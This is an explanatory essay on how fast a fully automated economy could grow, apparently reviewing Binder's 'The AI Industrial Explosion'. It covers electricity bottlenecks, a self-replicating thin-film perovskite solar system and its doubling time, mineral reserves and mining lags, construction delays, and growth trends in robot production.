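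Of the sectors that matter most for growth, utilities, which are mainly electricity, expand most slowly.

| Years until utilities output has grown | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current operating hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computers at central costs, current operating hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computers at central costs, plants running around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

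Machinery and metals double within months, and construction takes somewhat longer. Machinery makes up only about 1 per cent of American output, so doubling it takes few resources, and the planner needs much more of it. Energy is harder to expand because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare output to redirect towards it, and because power stations need a lot of equipment for each dollar of electricity they sell.

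However, the last sector to double may be held back by another sector. The machinery and construction industries limit how fast power stations can be built, and those industries start out small. Binder attributes the slow start to this shortage of capital goods. His results on saving support this, since raising reinvestment above about 70 per cent of output doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods are already expanding as fast as they can.

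Lags slow the transition much more than moderate consumption does. With plants running around the clock, utilities take this many years to double:

| Limit on reinvestment | No lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50 per cent of output | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30 per cent of output | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

A six-month lag delays the first doubling by about 20 months because it applies at every stage of construction. The planner has to build machinery plants, use their output to build more plants, and only then build most of the power stations. Limiting reinvestment to half of output adds only two or three months. Scrapping unneeded buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at best, because people still use most of what exists and houses don't contain much that a factory needs.

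The second doubling is faster because by then the economy has most of the machinery industry it needs. With a six-month lag and half of output reinvested, utilities take 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second.

The real transition could be slower than this, because investors might hesitate and the first automated builders would still be learning. It could also be faster, because companies will probably have built many robots and data centres before full automation arrives.

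### Power for AI data centres

AI companies are already short of electricity. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and data centres, reports that the American grid cannot keep up with their demand and that they have begun to generate their own power. Elon Musk's xAI built a gigawatt-scale power plant across the state line in Mississippi when Tennessee could not deliver power on time. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes on-site gas-fired generation as the main way AI companies get around the shortage. It counts 75 gigawatts of firm orders, about the output of 75 large nuclear reactors, although an order doesn't show how soon the equipment will arrive.

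Much of this shortage comes from permits and grid connections. By crossing a state line, xAI changed which officials it dealt with but not how long a power plant takes to manufacture. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, likewise argues that the United States has the technical ability to build the gas wells, pipelines and power stations that AI needs this decade, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. Its outlook for the period after 2030 is less optimistic because it forecasts that more of the power will come from nuclear and solar plants, whose infrastructure takes far longer to build than data centres do.

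Gas turbines also have a backlog of several years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves it out, as it does the backlog for transformers. That could be a mistake for the first few years of a transition, because turbine makers planned their current factories for much lower demand.

The transition model could easily miss a turbine shortage, because turbine makers are a small part of its machinery sector, a sector that can double within months in the model. In a comment on chips, posted as djbinder, Binder acknowledged that he might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector. If turbine makers took several years to expand, electricity supply could double more slowly than the model predicts, unless builders found other ways to generate power. Data-centre developers are already looking for alternatives to large turbines. SemiAnalysis reviews several, including piston engines, fuel cells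 and smaller turbines derived from jet engines.

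## How fast could a redesigned energy system double?

Most of the material in a silicon solar panel keeps it working outdoors for decades. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel only has to last long enough to help build its successors. Binder therefore designed a solar power system whose parts are as light as possible while still lasting one year. He estimated that this system could double in about 16 days, whereas today's silicon solar farms need about a year just to generate the energy used to make them.

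In online discussions of automated economies, some readers had cited that year as a limit on growth, and others had replied that no law of physics sets it. Binder tried to estimate what physics requires.

### Why using less material helps most

The energy needed to build something is its mass multiplied by its embodied energy per kilogram. A designer can reduce this energy by using less material or by finding processes that use less energy per kilogram.

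Thermodynamics limits the first option. Iron ore is iron combined with oxygen, and separating the two takes a minimum amount of energy in any furnace. Chemists can calculate this minimum, called the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, from standard tables. Binder compared it with the energy that industry uses today for 123 materials. For most of them, the minimum is between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram.

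The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes extra equipment to recover heat and control reactions. The plant then needs more energy to build, so the improvement is not worthwhile for an economy trying to copy its plants quickly.

Other materials are further from their theoretical minimum energy use but are also hard to improve. Titanium makers still use an old, energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. Copper's minimum is below zero because oxidising the sulphur in its ore releases more energy than freeing the metal takes, but miners still need energy to crush a lot of rock.

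Using less material can save much more energy than reducing the energy needed per kilogram. Most solid materials have embodied energies per kilogram within about a factor of ten of each other, while the layers of a solar panel can differ in thickness by a factor of a thousand. Binder therefore kept today's energy per kilogram in the main estimate and assumed everything would be thinner.

At the thermodynamic floor, fossil fuel and nuclear plants, like solar panels, would take days or weeks to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Binder set fossil fuels aside because they are finite and emit carbon dioxide, and nuclear power because large reactors take too long to build.

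### A solar farm made of plastic film

Binder's panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Machines would roll it out over the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that a layer half a micrometre thick is enough. In this design, called a tandem cell, the upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures the near-infrared light that passes through.

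| Part of the panel | Mass (grams per square metre) | Energy to make it (megajoules per square metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic sheets | 68 | 1.90 |
| Aluminium oxide moisture barriers | 6 | 1.20 |
| Perovskite layers | 5 | 0.29 |
| Steel staples | 11 | 0.14 |
| Other layers and assembly | 10 | 0.55 |
| Total | 100 | 4.08 |

Nearly half of the energy goes into ordinary plastic and only about 7 per cent into the perovskite.

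A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. At 25 per cent efficiency, the panel turns this into 50 watts, and dust, heat and wiring losses reduce that to 40. The panel alone would return its 4.08 megajoules in little more than a day. The 25 per cent figure is optimistic, since it is the top of the 22 to 25 per cent range that Binder expects full panels to achieve, though the best perovskite tandem cells have reached 28 per cent in the laboratory.

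The panels need cables, a converter and a power line to deliver their electricity. In the design, each hectare has a central converter that raises the voltage, and copper cables carry current to it from up to 50 metres away. Engineers would normally choose silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly, so Binder uses silicon, which makes the converter's iron core about 2.7 times heavier.

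Bare aluminium lines on steel towers then carry the power at 500 kilovolts. A higher voltage would need less aluminium but taller towers, and the total energy required is lowest at around 500 kilovolts.

The system stores energy for the night in iron-air batteries. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, and discharging rusts it again. Batteries usually take several times as much energy to make as they can hold, because the chemical bonds that store energy also take energy to create. Binder's battery takes 3.8 megajoules to make for each megajoule it stores, even though its main ingredient is almost free. More than a third of that goes into the first charge, part of which the battery never returns.

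Iron-air batteries return only about 55 per cent of the energy put into them. Lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90 per cent but need roughly ten times as much material for the same storage. A system that has to copy itself quickly should therefore use iron-air batteries and lay more solar film to make up for the lost energy.

### Ten days to pay back the energy

Binder's main case includes storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line. Its energy cost per watt of average power delivered is:

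| Component | Megajoules per watt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 17% |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.572 | 64% |
| Storage | 0.174 | 19% |
| Total | 0.90 | 100% |

One watt is one joule per second, so each watt of output takes 900,000 seconds to return 0.90 megajoules. This gives an energy payback time of 10.4 days, which would fall to 3.4 days if every process reached its thermodynamic floor.

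Most of the energy goes into delivering the power, so the result depends heavily on distance.

| Distance to users | Payback without storage (days) | Payback with storage (days) | With storage, at the thermodynamic floor (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 km | 2.7 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 500 km | 6.7 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 | 28.4 | 9.9 |

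Storage is worth building when power has to travel long distances. Without it, the transmission line has to carry the whole noon peak and sits idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium as a line that delivers the same energy steadily.

An error in the estimate for the panels would therefore change the payback time only modestly. If the panels were half as efficient and the system needed twice as many, the payback time would rise from 10.4 days to a little over 12.

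### Adding the factories

With a payback time of 10.4 days, the energy system could double in about a week if the factories that make the panels, lines and batteries already existed. But the factories would have to double too, and building them also takes energy.

Binder measures this with a breakeven time, which is how long a plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes about 2.6 terajoules to build, mostly for its carbon blocks and steel shell. It produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, with an embodied energy of 62 terajoules, so it breaks even after 16 days.

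If the cell ran for ten years, building it would add less than half a per cent to the energy used per tonne of aluminium, which is why studies of embodied energy can usually ignore factories. But building a cell takes as much energy as it uses in 16 days. If the number of cells had to grow by 5 per cent a day, each day's new cells would take 5 per cent of 16 days' energy, or 80 per cent of what the existing cells use in a day to make aluminium.

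Every other step works in the same way. If a step contributes some number of days to the payback time, its factories add that number multiplied by their breakeven time and by the growth rate. Binder worked this out for 36 processes, of which these add the most:

| Process | Contribution to the payback time (days) | Breakeven time of the plant (days) | The two multiplied (days squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
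| Aluminium smelting | 2.97 | 16 | 46.1 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 28.9 |
| Making silicon power switches | 0.12 | 151 | 17.3 |
| Smelting and refining copper | 0.38 | 21 | 7.9 |
| Making the battery catalyst | 0.05 | 150 | 7.5 |
| All other processes | 6.5 | | 46 |
| Total | 10.4 | | 154 |

Silicon switches account for about 1 per cent of the energy used to make the solar power system itself but 11 per cent of the energy used to build the factories behind it, because a chip plant takes so much energy to build compared with what it processes.

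With the growth rate g measured per day, the full payback time is 10.4 + 154g. The growth rate is 1 divided by the payback time, so

154g² + 10.4g = 1

The positive solution is g = 0.0536 per day, or about 20 per year, so the system doubles in 13 days. At that rate, 56 per cent of its electricity goes into making new panels, lines and batteries, and the other 44 per cent into building new factories.

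### Adding the delays

The equation leaves out the time it takes to turn materials into finished equipment. To correct this, Binder estimated how long each step would take if robots were plentiful and the next machine were always ready.

Most steps in making the solar power system take hours. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week because the metal builds up slowly on electrodes, but these metals account for only about 4 per cent of the energy. For about two-thirds of the energy, the wait is a day or two, mostly because a solar field that robots finish at sunset can't produce power until morning. The average wait is 2.4 days.

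Factories take longer. Claude estimated two to three weeks for most plants, including the time to produce their materials, assemble them and start them up. The hottest plants, such as aluminium smelters and porcelain kilns, would take up to five weeks because their linings crack if they warm up too quickly.

With these delays, the doubling time rises from 13 to 16 days in the main case. Binder's other designs range from nine days to a little over three weeks:

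| Design | Doubling time without delays (days) | With delays (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km, no storage | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| 0 km, with storage | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 13 | 16 |

These figures assume that all the factories stand side by side. In practice, materials would spend time on trains and in warehouses between factories, and each material would pass through two or three of these links. Binder found that even with a twelve-day delay on every link, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. He expects good planning to cut most of these delays to less than a day.

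The construction times are harder to accept, since even the fastest builders of large plants now need about six months. If every plant took that long and used its materials evenly over that time, the same equation would give a doubling time of about 33 days instead of 16, still far shorter than the 19 months for today's solar farms.

### How much depends on lighter factories?

The plants in this calculation exist only as lists of materials that Claude produced. Binder asked Claude for the lightest plant that could do each job for one year at today's efficiency. Designing for minimum weight could easily leave out something heavy, so Binder compared the plants' breakeven times with those of similar industries in the 2017 tables.

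For the ten processes that matter most, today's industries usually take one to six times as long to break even as the redesigned versions. The exception is the fleet of delivery vehicles, which would break even 19 times as fast as today's trucking industry, partly because it would run day and night. Two of the new plants are heavier than their modern counterparts.

Putting today's breakeven times for these ten processes into the equation raises the doubling time from 13 days to about 18. The result doesn't depend much on the factories because they account for less than half of the energy. Even if all 36 plants took four times as much energy to build as Claude estimated, the system would double in about 21 days. If each plant also took six months to build, it would double in about six weeks.

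As a broader check, Binder also priced the materials in the new solar system at 2017 prices and put them into the input-output tables, so that every supplier used as much capital as it does today. This gave a doubling time of 32 days. He concluded that even today's factories could double the system in about a month.

This comparison uses the 13-day figure, so it leaves out construction delays. If those delays averaged three months for everything, the 32-day doubling time would rise to about 75 days, although the true effect would be smaller because the film takes only days to make. The check also assumes that the solar design works, and it can't detect a missing component.

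The 32-day limit also accounts for the energy system alone. If every other sector used 2017 methods, the whole economy would still need at least five and a half months to double.

### Would perovskite panels last a year outdoors?

The most doubted component of the design is perovskite, which breaks down in contact with water. Ordinary panels set a very high standard for durability. *Production of Upgraded Metallurgical Grade (UMG) silicon* (2026) describes outdoor tests in which standard silicon modules lost about 0.2 per cent of their performance a year over two years.

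There is much less evidence of this kind for perovskites. According to *Lessons from Chalcopyrites for Scaling Thin Film Perovskite Photovoltaic Technology* (2025), they were still pre-commercial, and developers relied mainly on accelerated tests, with limited field data. The paper cites CIGS, an older thin-film material with decades of outdoor use, as a warning. Commercial CIGS panels developed faults that accelerated indoor tests had missed, including moisture leaking in at the edges and damage from the high voltage of the whole system.

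Both faults could affect Binder's panel. It would run at 1,500 volts, the usual maximum for solar farms, and only plastic and about a micrometre of aluminium oxide on each face would protect it from water. Binder assumes that factories would apply this oxide barrier with faster methods than makers of flexible electronics use today. It is unclear whether such a barrier would keep water out for a year.

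Shade can also damage the cells, because when one cell in a row is in shadow, its neighbours can drive current backwards through it. *Degradation Dynamics of Perovskite Solar Cells Under Fixed Reverse Current Injection* (2026) reports tests of this in darkness, in weak light and with part of the cell covered. The damage depended on how far the shaded cell's current fell below that of its neighbours, whatever the pattern of shade. Film lying on the ground would collect dust, leaves and sand, so its wiring would have to protect the shaded cells.

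The most encouraging evidence is that some perovskite cells have stayed outdoors for years. *LLM tools in the prediction of the stability of perovskite solar cells* (2025) reproduces measurements of two cells that researchers monitored outdoors in Berlin from 2021 to 2024. Two cells are far too few to estimate how often panels would fail. These cells also had one perovskite layer rather than two, and they were not tested as plastic film stapled to the ground and exposed to wind.

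A fast-growing system needs much less durability than a commercial solar farm. If every panel failed after three months, factories in a system that doubled every 16 days would have to make only about 2 per cent more panels to keep up, because very few would be that old. If every panel failed after one month, they would have to make about 36 per cent more. Even that would slow growth only slightly, because panels account for only a sixth of the energy.

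So the design needs some very thin, light panel that survives for a few months, but perovskites don't have to match silicon. If no such panel could, and builders had to go back to something like today's silicon panels, the two-week estimate would fail completely.

### The battery, the weather and the land

Binder considers the battery's catalyst the biggest open assumption in the storage design. The catalyst helps the battery take oxygen from the air, but researchers have shown it working for only hundreds of the almost 9,000 hours in a year. If it failed, the system would need only roughly 6 per cent more panels, because simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency from 55 to about 50 per cent.

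The amount of storage seems a more serious weakness. The energy budgeted for storage would build enough batteries to hold about twelve hours of average output. That covers a night but not several cloudy days, and it can't carry summer power into winter. Three days of storage would raise the energy payback time from 10 days to roughly 20. The alternative is to let factories stand idle in bad weather, which would slow growth because fewer machines would be working on an average day. The problem would be smallest in deserts near the equator.

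Land limits how long the growth could last. After losses in storage and transmission, each square metre of film delivers about 26 watts. Supplying the world's present 18 terawatts would take about 680,000 square kilometres of film, nearly the area of Texas. For the next doubling, machines would have to lay the same area again in 16 days, or roughly the area of the Netherlands every day.

An area the size of the Sahara would provide about 240 terawatts of solar power. An economy starting from today's energy use would fill that area in fewer than four doublings, or about two months. It could then spread to less sunny land, but landowners, governments and residents might object well before then.

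### Why two weeks is an upper limit

Binder's limit applies to this design and isn't a law of physics. Processes with energy use closer to the thermodynamic minimum could shorten the payback time, as could placing factories beside the panels. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days for very advanced machines that do everything locally, without sending power over long distances.

The more important errors probably make the 13-day doubling time too short. At that rate, all of the electricity goes into the solar power system and its factories, leaving none for computers, vehicles, mines that serve other industries, or people. If only half of the electricity were available for expanding the energy supply, the doubling time would rise to 21 days, even without delays.

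The equation also leaves out some machinery. It includes the smelter that makes aluminium for power lines, but not the machines that would build more smelters, or the machines that would build those machines. If all this equipment had the same average breakeven time as the plants Binder did include, about 15 days, the doubling time would rise from 13 days to between 17 and 18. Machine tools and chip plants may well take longer to break even.

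All these omissions make the 16-day estimate too fast, so it is not a prediction. The design also assumes abundant robots and decades of engineering progress before the first doubling starts. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity to take about four years in an economy that starts with today's machines.

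## Could mining, metals and construction keep up?

Binder's two-week estimate for solar power assumes that metals and buildings are ready as soon as the factories need them. That assumption could be wrong if the ground doesn't hold enough of some material at a bearable cost, or if mines, smelters and buildings take too long to add.

Iodine, an ingredient of the perovskite layers in Binder's solar film, illustrates the difference. Schnebele's *Iodine* (2026), a chapter of the US Geological Survey's yearly mineral summaries, lists reserves of more than 6.3 million tonnes, counting only deposits that companies could profitably mine today. Annual production outside the United States is about 34,000 tonnes. Enough solar film to supply the world's present 18 terawatts would contain about 1.6 million tonnes of iodine, which is a quarter of the reserves but 47 years of production at that rate.

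### Why poorer ore needs more equipment

In 1900, miners dug copper ore that was about 2 per cent metal. Today's average is roughly 0.5 per cent, so a mine has to dig and crush about 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper. If the grade halves again, the mine will need about twice as many trucks, crushers and grinding mills to produce the same amount of copper. The smelter won't need more equipment, because the mill turns the ore into a concentrate that is about 30 per cent copper, whatever the ore's grade.

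*The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore assumes that the capital needed to mine a tonne of metal doubles whenever the ore grade halves. Published studies of energy use have found both smaller and larger increases. Fizaine and Court found that across 34 metals, halving the grade raises energy use by only about 50%, but their figure includes smelting. Koppelaar and Koppelaar looked at mining and milling alone and found that energy use more than doubles, because poorer ores also need finer grinding.

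Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so an economy with twice as much of everything would need another 800 million tonnes. The last three columns of the table below give the mining capital needed per tonne of metal, as a multiple of today's.

| Size of the economy | New copper needed (million tonnes) | Poorest copper ore in use | Copper | Nickel | Iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
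| 2 times today's | 800 | 0.37% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 times | 3,200 | 0.25% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 7,200 | 0.15% | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.4 |

*Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) puts world reserves at 980 million tonnes, enough for the economy to double once. Including those reserves, geologists have identified 1.5 billion tonnes of unmined copper, and they estimate that another 3.5 billion tonnes are undiscovered. (Binder's figure of 2.1 billion tonnes for identified copper includes 600 million that people have already mined.) An economy five times today's size would need more than twice the identified unmined copper, and one ten times today's size would need more than the identified and undiscovered copper combined.

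The multiplier of 3.3 for a tenfold economy is therefore probably too low, and Binder says the smooth trend probably breaks down around there. Below a grade of about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and grinding can't free them. A plant would have to break down the whole rock chemically, which would take perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Long before that, builders would switch to aluminium, which makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust. Aluminium conducts 61 per cent as well as copper, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to match a copper one, but it weighs only half as much. On the figures in Binder's solar design, aluminium takes about twice as much energy per kilogram to make as copper, so the metal for either cable takes about the same energy to make. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about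 1.3 times as large and heavy, which would matter more in a robot's arm than in a substation.

Iron production is much easier to expand. Iron ores range from about 30 to 65 per cent iron, so getting a tonne of iron from the poorest ore takes only about twice as much digging as from the richest. Some existing capacity is also unused. According to USGS's *Iron Ore* (2026), one company fully idled one Minnesota mine and partly idled another in a year when world steel demand was flat.

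Some minor metals would be harder to supply than copper. The strongest heat-resistant magnets for motors are 2 to 4 per cent dysprosium, a rare earth that occurs mixed with others in fixed proportions. Miners would have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of mixed rare earths for each tonne of dysprosium they wanted. In an economy five times the size of today's, each tonne of dysprosium would take about four times as much mining capital as it does now. Motors can use ferrite magnets instead, but these deliver about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

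### How much poorer ore would slow growth

When Binder raised the capital needed for mining by realistic amounts in the American tables, growth fell by only about 0.02 from its central rate of 0.79 per year. He assumed two to three times today's capital for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, and about one and a half times for iron and other ores. Even if mining the first four metals took 20 times as much capital, the growth rate would still be 0.75.

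The effect is small because mining makes up only about 4 per cent of what goes into new capital. The estimate may also be too pessimistic, since it allows no substitution between metals.

Lilley, a copper fund manager quoted in Fastmarkets' *Copper's new fundamental*, instead expects AI to move the constraint from labour to raw materials. He has an interest in people believing this, but the two views are partly compatible, because copper could become much more expensive and make mine owners rich while remaining a small part of the cost of a factory.

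If depletion raised the equipment needed to extract oil and gas fivefold, it would slow growth about ten times as much as poorer metal ores would. Oil and gas extraction is by far the largest mining industry, and its products don't accumulate as copper does. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that only about a third of the oil ever extracted went into building today's capital, and that people burned the rest for transport, heating and other everyday uses. Natural gas would last longer, since people have used only 16 per cent of the recoverable total.

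### Materials for the solar power system

A solar economy would avoid most of that cost but need large amounts of a few unusual elements. Binder added up the materials his design would contain at different sizes. Masses below are in millions of tonnes, and the last column shows reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW (1 PW) | Reserves | Power at which reserves run out |
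|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,750 | 27,500 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

The copper and iodine reserves match the Geological Survey's current figures. Starting from 18 terawatts, the system would use up the known reserves of caesium and iodine in fewer than two doublings, or about a month if each doubling takes 16 days.

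Binder names tin as the next element to run short, but on his numbers nickel reserves would run out at nearly the same point. Copper reserves would run out at about 1,100 terawatts, although undiscovered copper could make the supply last until panels covered most of the world's land. These limits are remote, since covering the whole Sahara with panels would provide only about 240 terawatts.

Caesium is scarce enough that users already avoid it. Tuck (2026), in *Cesium*, notes that most applications take only a few grams and many now use other minerals. Binder thinks perovskites without caesium should be possible, but they would still have to survive outdoors for months, which is already the most doubtful part of the design.

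Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater, which contains about 90 billion tonnes of it. But the concentration is so low that a plant would have to process about 17 million tonnes of water for each tonne of iodine. Even with perfect recovery, lifting the water by ten metres would take about 1.6 gigajoules per kilogram of iodine and add nearly two days to the system's ten-day energy payback time. That energy use is manageable, but the pumps and filters would require a huge industry of their own, which his estimate doesn't include.

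### How long it takes to open a mine

A speaker on Suits and Boots, a podcast about sustainable business, says that new mineral supply usually takes two to five years. This estimate covers expanding existing mines and finishing ones already under development, so a mine that starts with a search for ore would take longer. Kathleen Quirk, chief executive of the copper producer Freeport-McMoRan, says in Fastmarkets' *Freeport-McMoRan’s Kathleen Quirk says copper scarcity means companies are buying* that firms prefer to buy copper mines rather than build them because building is "very long term and uncertain".

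Mining output has grown slowly by the standards of an automated economy, even where demand was strong. USGS reports that lithium production rose from 6,100 tonnes in 1994, not counting the United States, to 290,000 tonnes worldwide in 2025. That is a doubling about every five and a half years. Rare-earth production took about twelve years to double over the same period. These rates partly reflect how fast demand grew, so we can't infer from them how fast miners could have expanded with unlimited money and labour.

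Permits can account for almost the whole delay in starting to mine a deposit. In part of the Pacific, lumps of metal ore lying on the seabed contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, more than all the reserves on land. Vehicles could vacuum up the lumps without drilling or blasting. But as of 2025 nobody had mined them commercially, which Binder attributes to the International Seabed Authority's unfinished rules rather than to the technology.

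On land, a mining company that didn't have to wait for permits would still have to strip away the rock above the ore and build a mill, roads and a power supply. If permits and financing took up half of the two to five years, the physical work would take between one and two and a half years. Binder assumes that automation would cut start-up times in mining and other heavy industries to about a third. If all the physical work sped up that much, it would take four to ten months.

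Metal plants also take time to build. USGS's *Tin* (2026) describes a $65 million tin plant in Virginia whose owner began construction in September 2025 and expected to start operating it by late 2026.

### Putting up buildings

Buildings and other structures make up about half of all capital by value, and construction would account for 19.5 per cent of output in the fastest-growing mix. Delays in construction therefore affect growth much more than delays in mining do. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these growth rates when equipment has no lag:

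| Average lag for structures | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 11 months |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 14 months |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 17 months |

The average lag is about half the construction time, so the last row corresponds to projects that take four years. Most factories take one to two years. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days, which means an average lag of just under three months and would slow this economy's growth by only about 0.06 per year. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could plausibly cut most large projects to between three and six months.

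Some steps don't go faster with more workers. Binder allows two weeks for precast concrete to cure, and one to two weeks for a smelter or kiln to heat up. The heating adds more to the cost. In his solar estimate, the aluminium cell stands on 86 tonnes of concrete, which is over two-fifths of its mass but takes less than 3 per cent of the energy used to build it. A builder can pour the concrete first and have the expensive parts arrive once it has hardened, but all of those parts are in place and idle while the cell heats up. In an economy that doubles every 16 days, a week of heating raises the cost of the cell by about a third, and two weeks by about four-fifths.

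### From one-year doublings to two-week ones

Binder's judgement that mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much relies partly on own payback times from the 2017 tables. The own payback time for iron and steel is 18 days, which would allow steel output to double in under two weeks even with 2017 equipment. But an own payback time gives only a generous upper limit on how fast a sector can grow, and the steel figure also leaves out construction delays.

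Poorer ore could slow growth more in a faster-growing economy. At a growth rate of 0.79 per year, the payback time of the whole economy is about 15 months, and the loss of 0.02 from poorer ore is equivalent to adding about 12 days to it. An economy that doubles every 16 days has a payback time of only 23 days. If poorer ore still added 12 days to the payback time, the doubling time would rise to about 24 days. Lighter designs and better mines would probably reduce that delay, but nobody has estimated by how much.

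The amount of metal in the ground limits how many times the economy can double, however fast it grows, but a fast economy would reach poor ores much sooner. Growing fivefold takes about two years at a growth rate of 0.79 per year, and 37 days at the speed of Binder's solar system. Unless builders had switched to aluminium, geologists would have to discover more than a billion tonnes of copper in that time.

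Delays make the biggest difference. A three-month lag raises the cost of a building by about a fifth in an economy growing at 0.79 per year, but more than fiftyfold in one that doubles every 16 days.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an economy would double every 16 days if all its capital entered service at once. Mines account for 4 per cent of the cost of new capital and structures for half, roughly as they do now. The lag formula then gives these doubling times when only one of the two takes time to build:

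| What takes time to build | Construction time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mines | 4 months | 20 days |
| Mines | 10 months | 32 days |
| Mines | 2 years | 2 months |
| Mines | 5 years | 4 months |
| Structures | 2 weeks | 18 days |
| Structures | 168 days | 41 days |

These figures are only illustrative, because the shares would change in a redesigned economy. They suggest that Binder is right about bulk materials if robots can open mines within a few months. If opening a mine still took two to five years, as it does today, mining alone would rule out doubling every two weeks, even though it is a small part of the economy.

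Buildings are a larger share of capital, but designers have more ways to avoid them. Solar film needs no building, and many machines could stand outdoors or under light steel roofs that crews put up in days. Doing without conventional buildings would be much harder for chip plants, which need very clean and stable surroundings.

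## Could robots, vehicles and machine tools keep up?

A new factory building needs machines before it can produce anything. In a fully automated economy, other machines have to make them, and robots have to install and run them. Nobody seems to have designed a gear factory that could copy itself quickly, as Binder did for a solar farm, so the evidence is more indirect. It comes from how fast robot makers and wartime factories have expanded, and from rough estimates of how long a set of machines would take to build another set.

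### From a robot's elbow to a grinding machine

The elbow of a humanoid robot contains an electric motor, which spins fast but with little force. A reducer, a compact set of precision gears between the motor and the forearm, slows the rotation and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Bearings hold the shafts in place, and a sensor called an encoder measures the angle of the joint.

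Each of these parts needs machines to make it. A cutting machine shapes the reducer's gear teeth from soft steel, a furnace hardens them, and a grinder brings them to within micrometres of the intended shape. Bearing makers grind balls and rings in much the same way. Motor makers stamp thin sheets of magnetic steel, insulate and stack them, and wind copper wire around the stack.

The grinder is a machine tool, a powered machine that shapes solid parts, usually by cutting metal. Other machine tools, including grinders, made its motors, its bearings and the precise screws that position its grinding wheel. A workshop can even make its own drill bits by cutting them from soft steel and hardening them with heat, then use them to cut more soft steel. Apart from bulk materials and electronics, everything needed to make a machine tool can be traced back to other machine tools.

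Between about 1750 and 1840, toolmakers worked out how to make more precise tools with less precise ones, as the engineer Carl Feynman points out in a discussion of his forum post *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*. So precision doesn't have to get worse with each generation of machines.

Because of this loop, a shortage of one part can slow the expansion of all the others. To double its output, a robot maker needs twice as many reducers. The reducer makers need more grinders, and the grinder makers need more bearings, screws and motors, and more robots for assembly.

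### How fast robot production is growing

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked how quickly manufacturers could increase robot production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that people would still run the factories and left out robots building robots. Their projections therefore describe how an automated economy might start, and it could later grow faster.

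| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid production has the fastest growth trend, but also the least reliable, because makers started from a few hundred units and most of their customers bought the robots for research or publicity. If the trend continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but Denain and Rivière consider this very speculative. They trust the trend for quadrupeds more, because customers already use those robots for inspection and security.

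Humanoid production has kept growing at nearly the same pace since then. The market research firm Counterpoint also counted 16,000 humanoids for 2025. In *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), it counted over 22,000 for the first half of 2026 and expected more than 50,000 for the whole year, which would mean a doubling time of about seven months. According to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), Counterpoint counted over 16,000 in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months.

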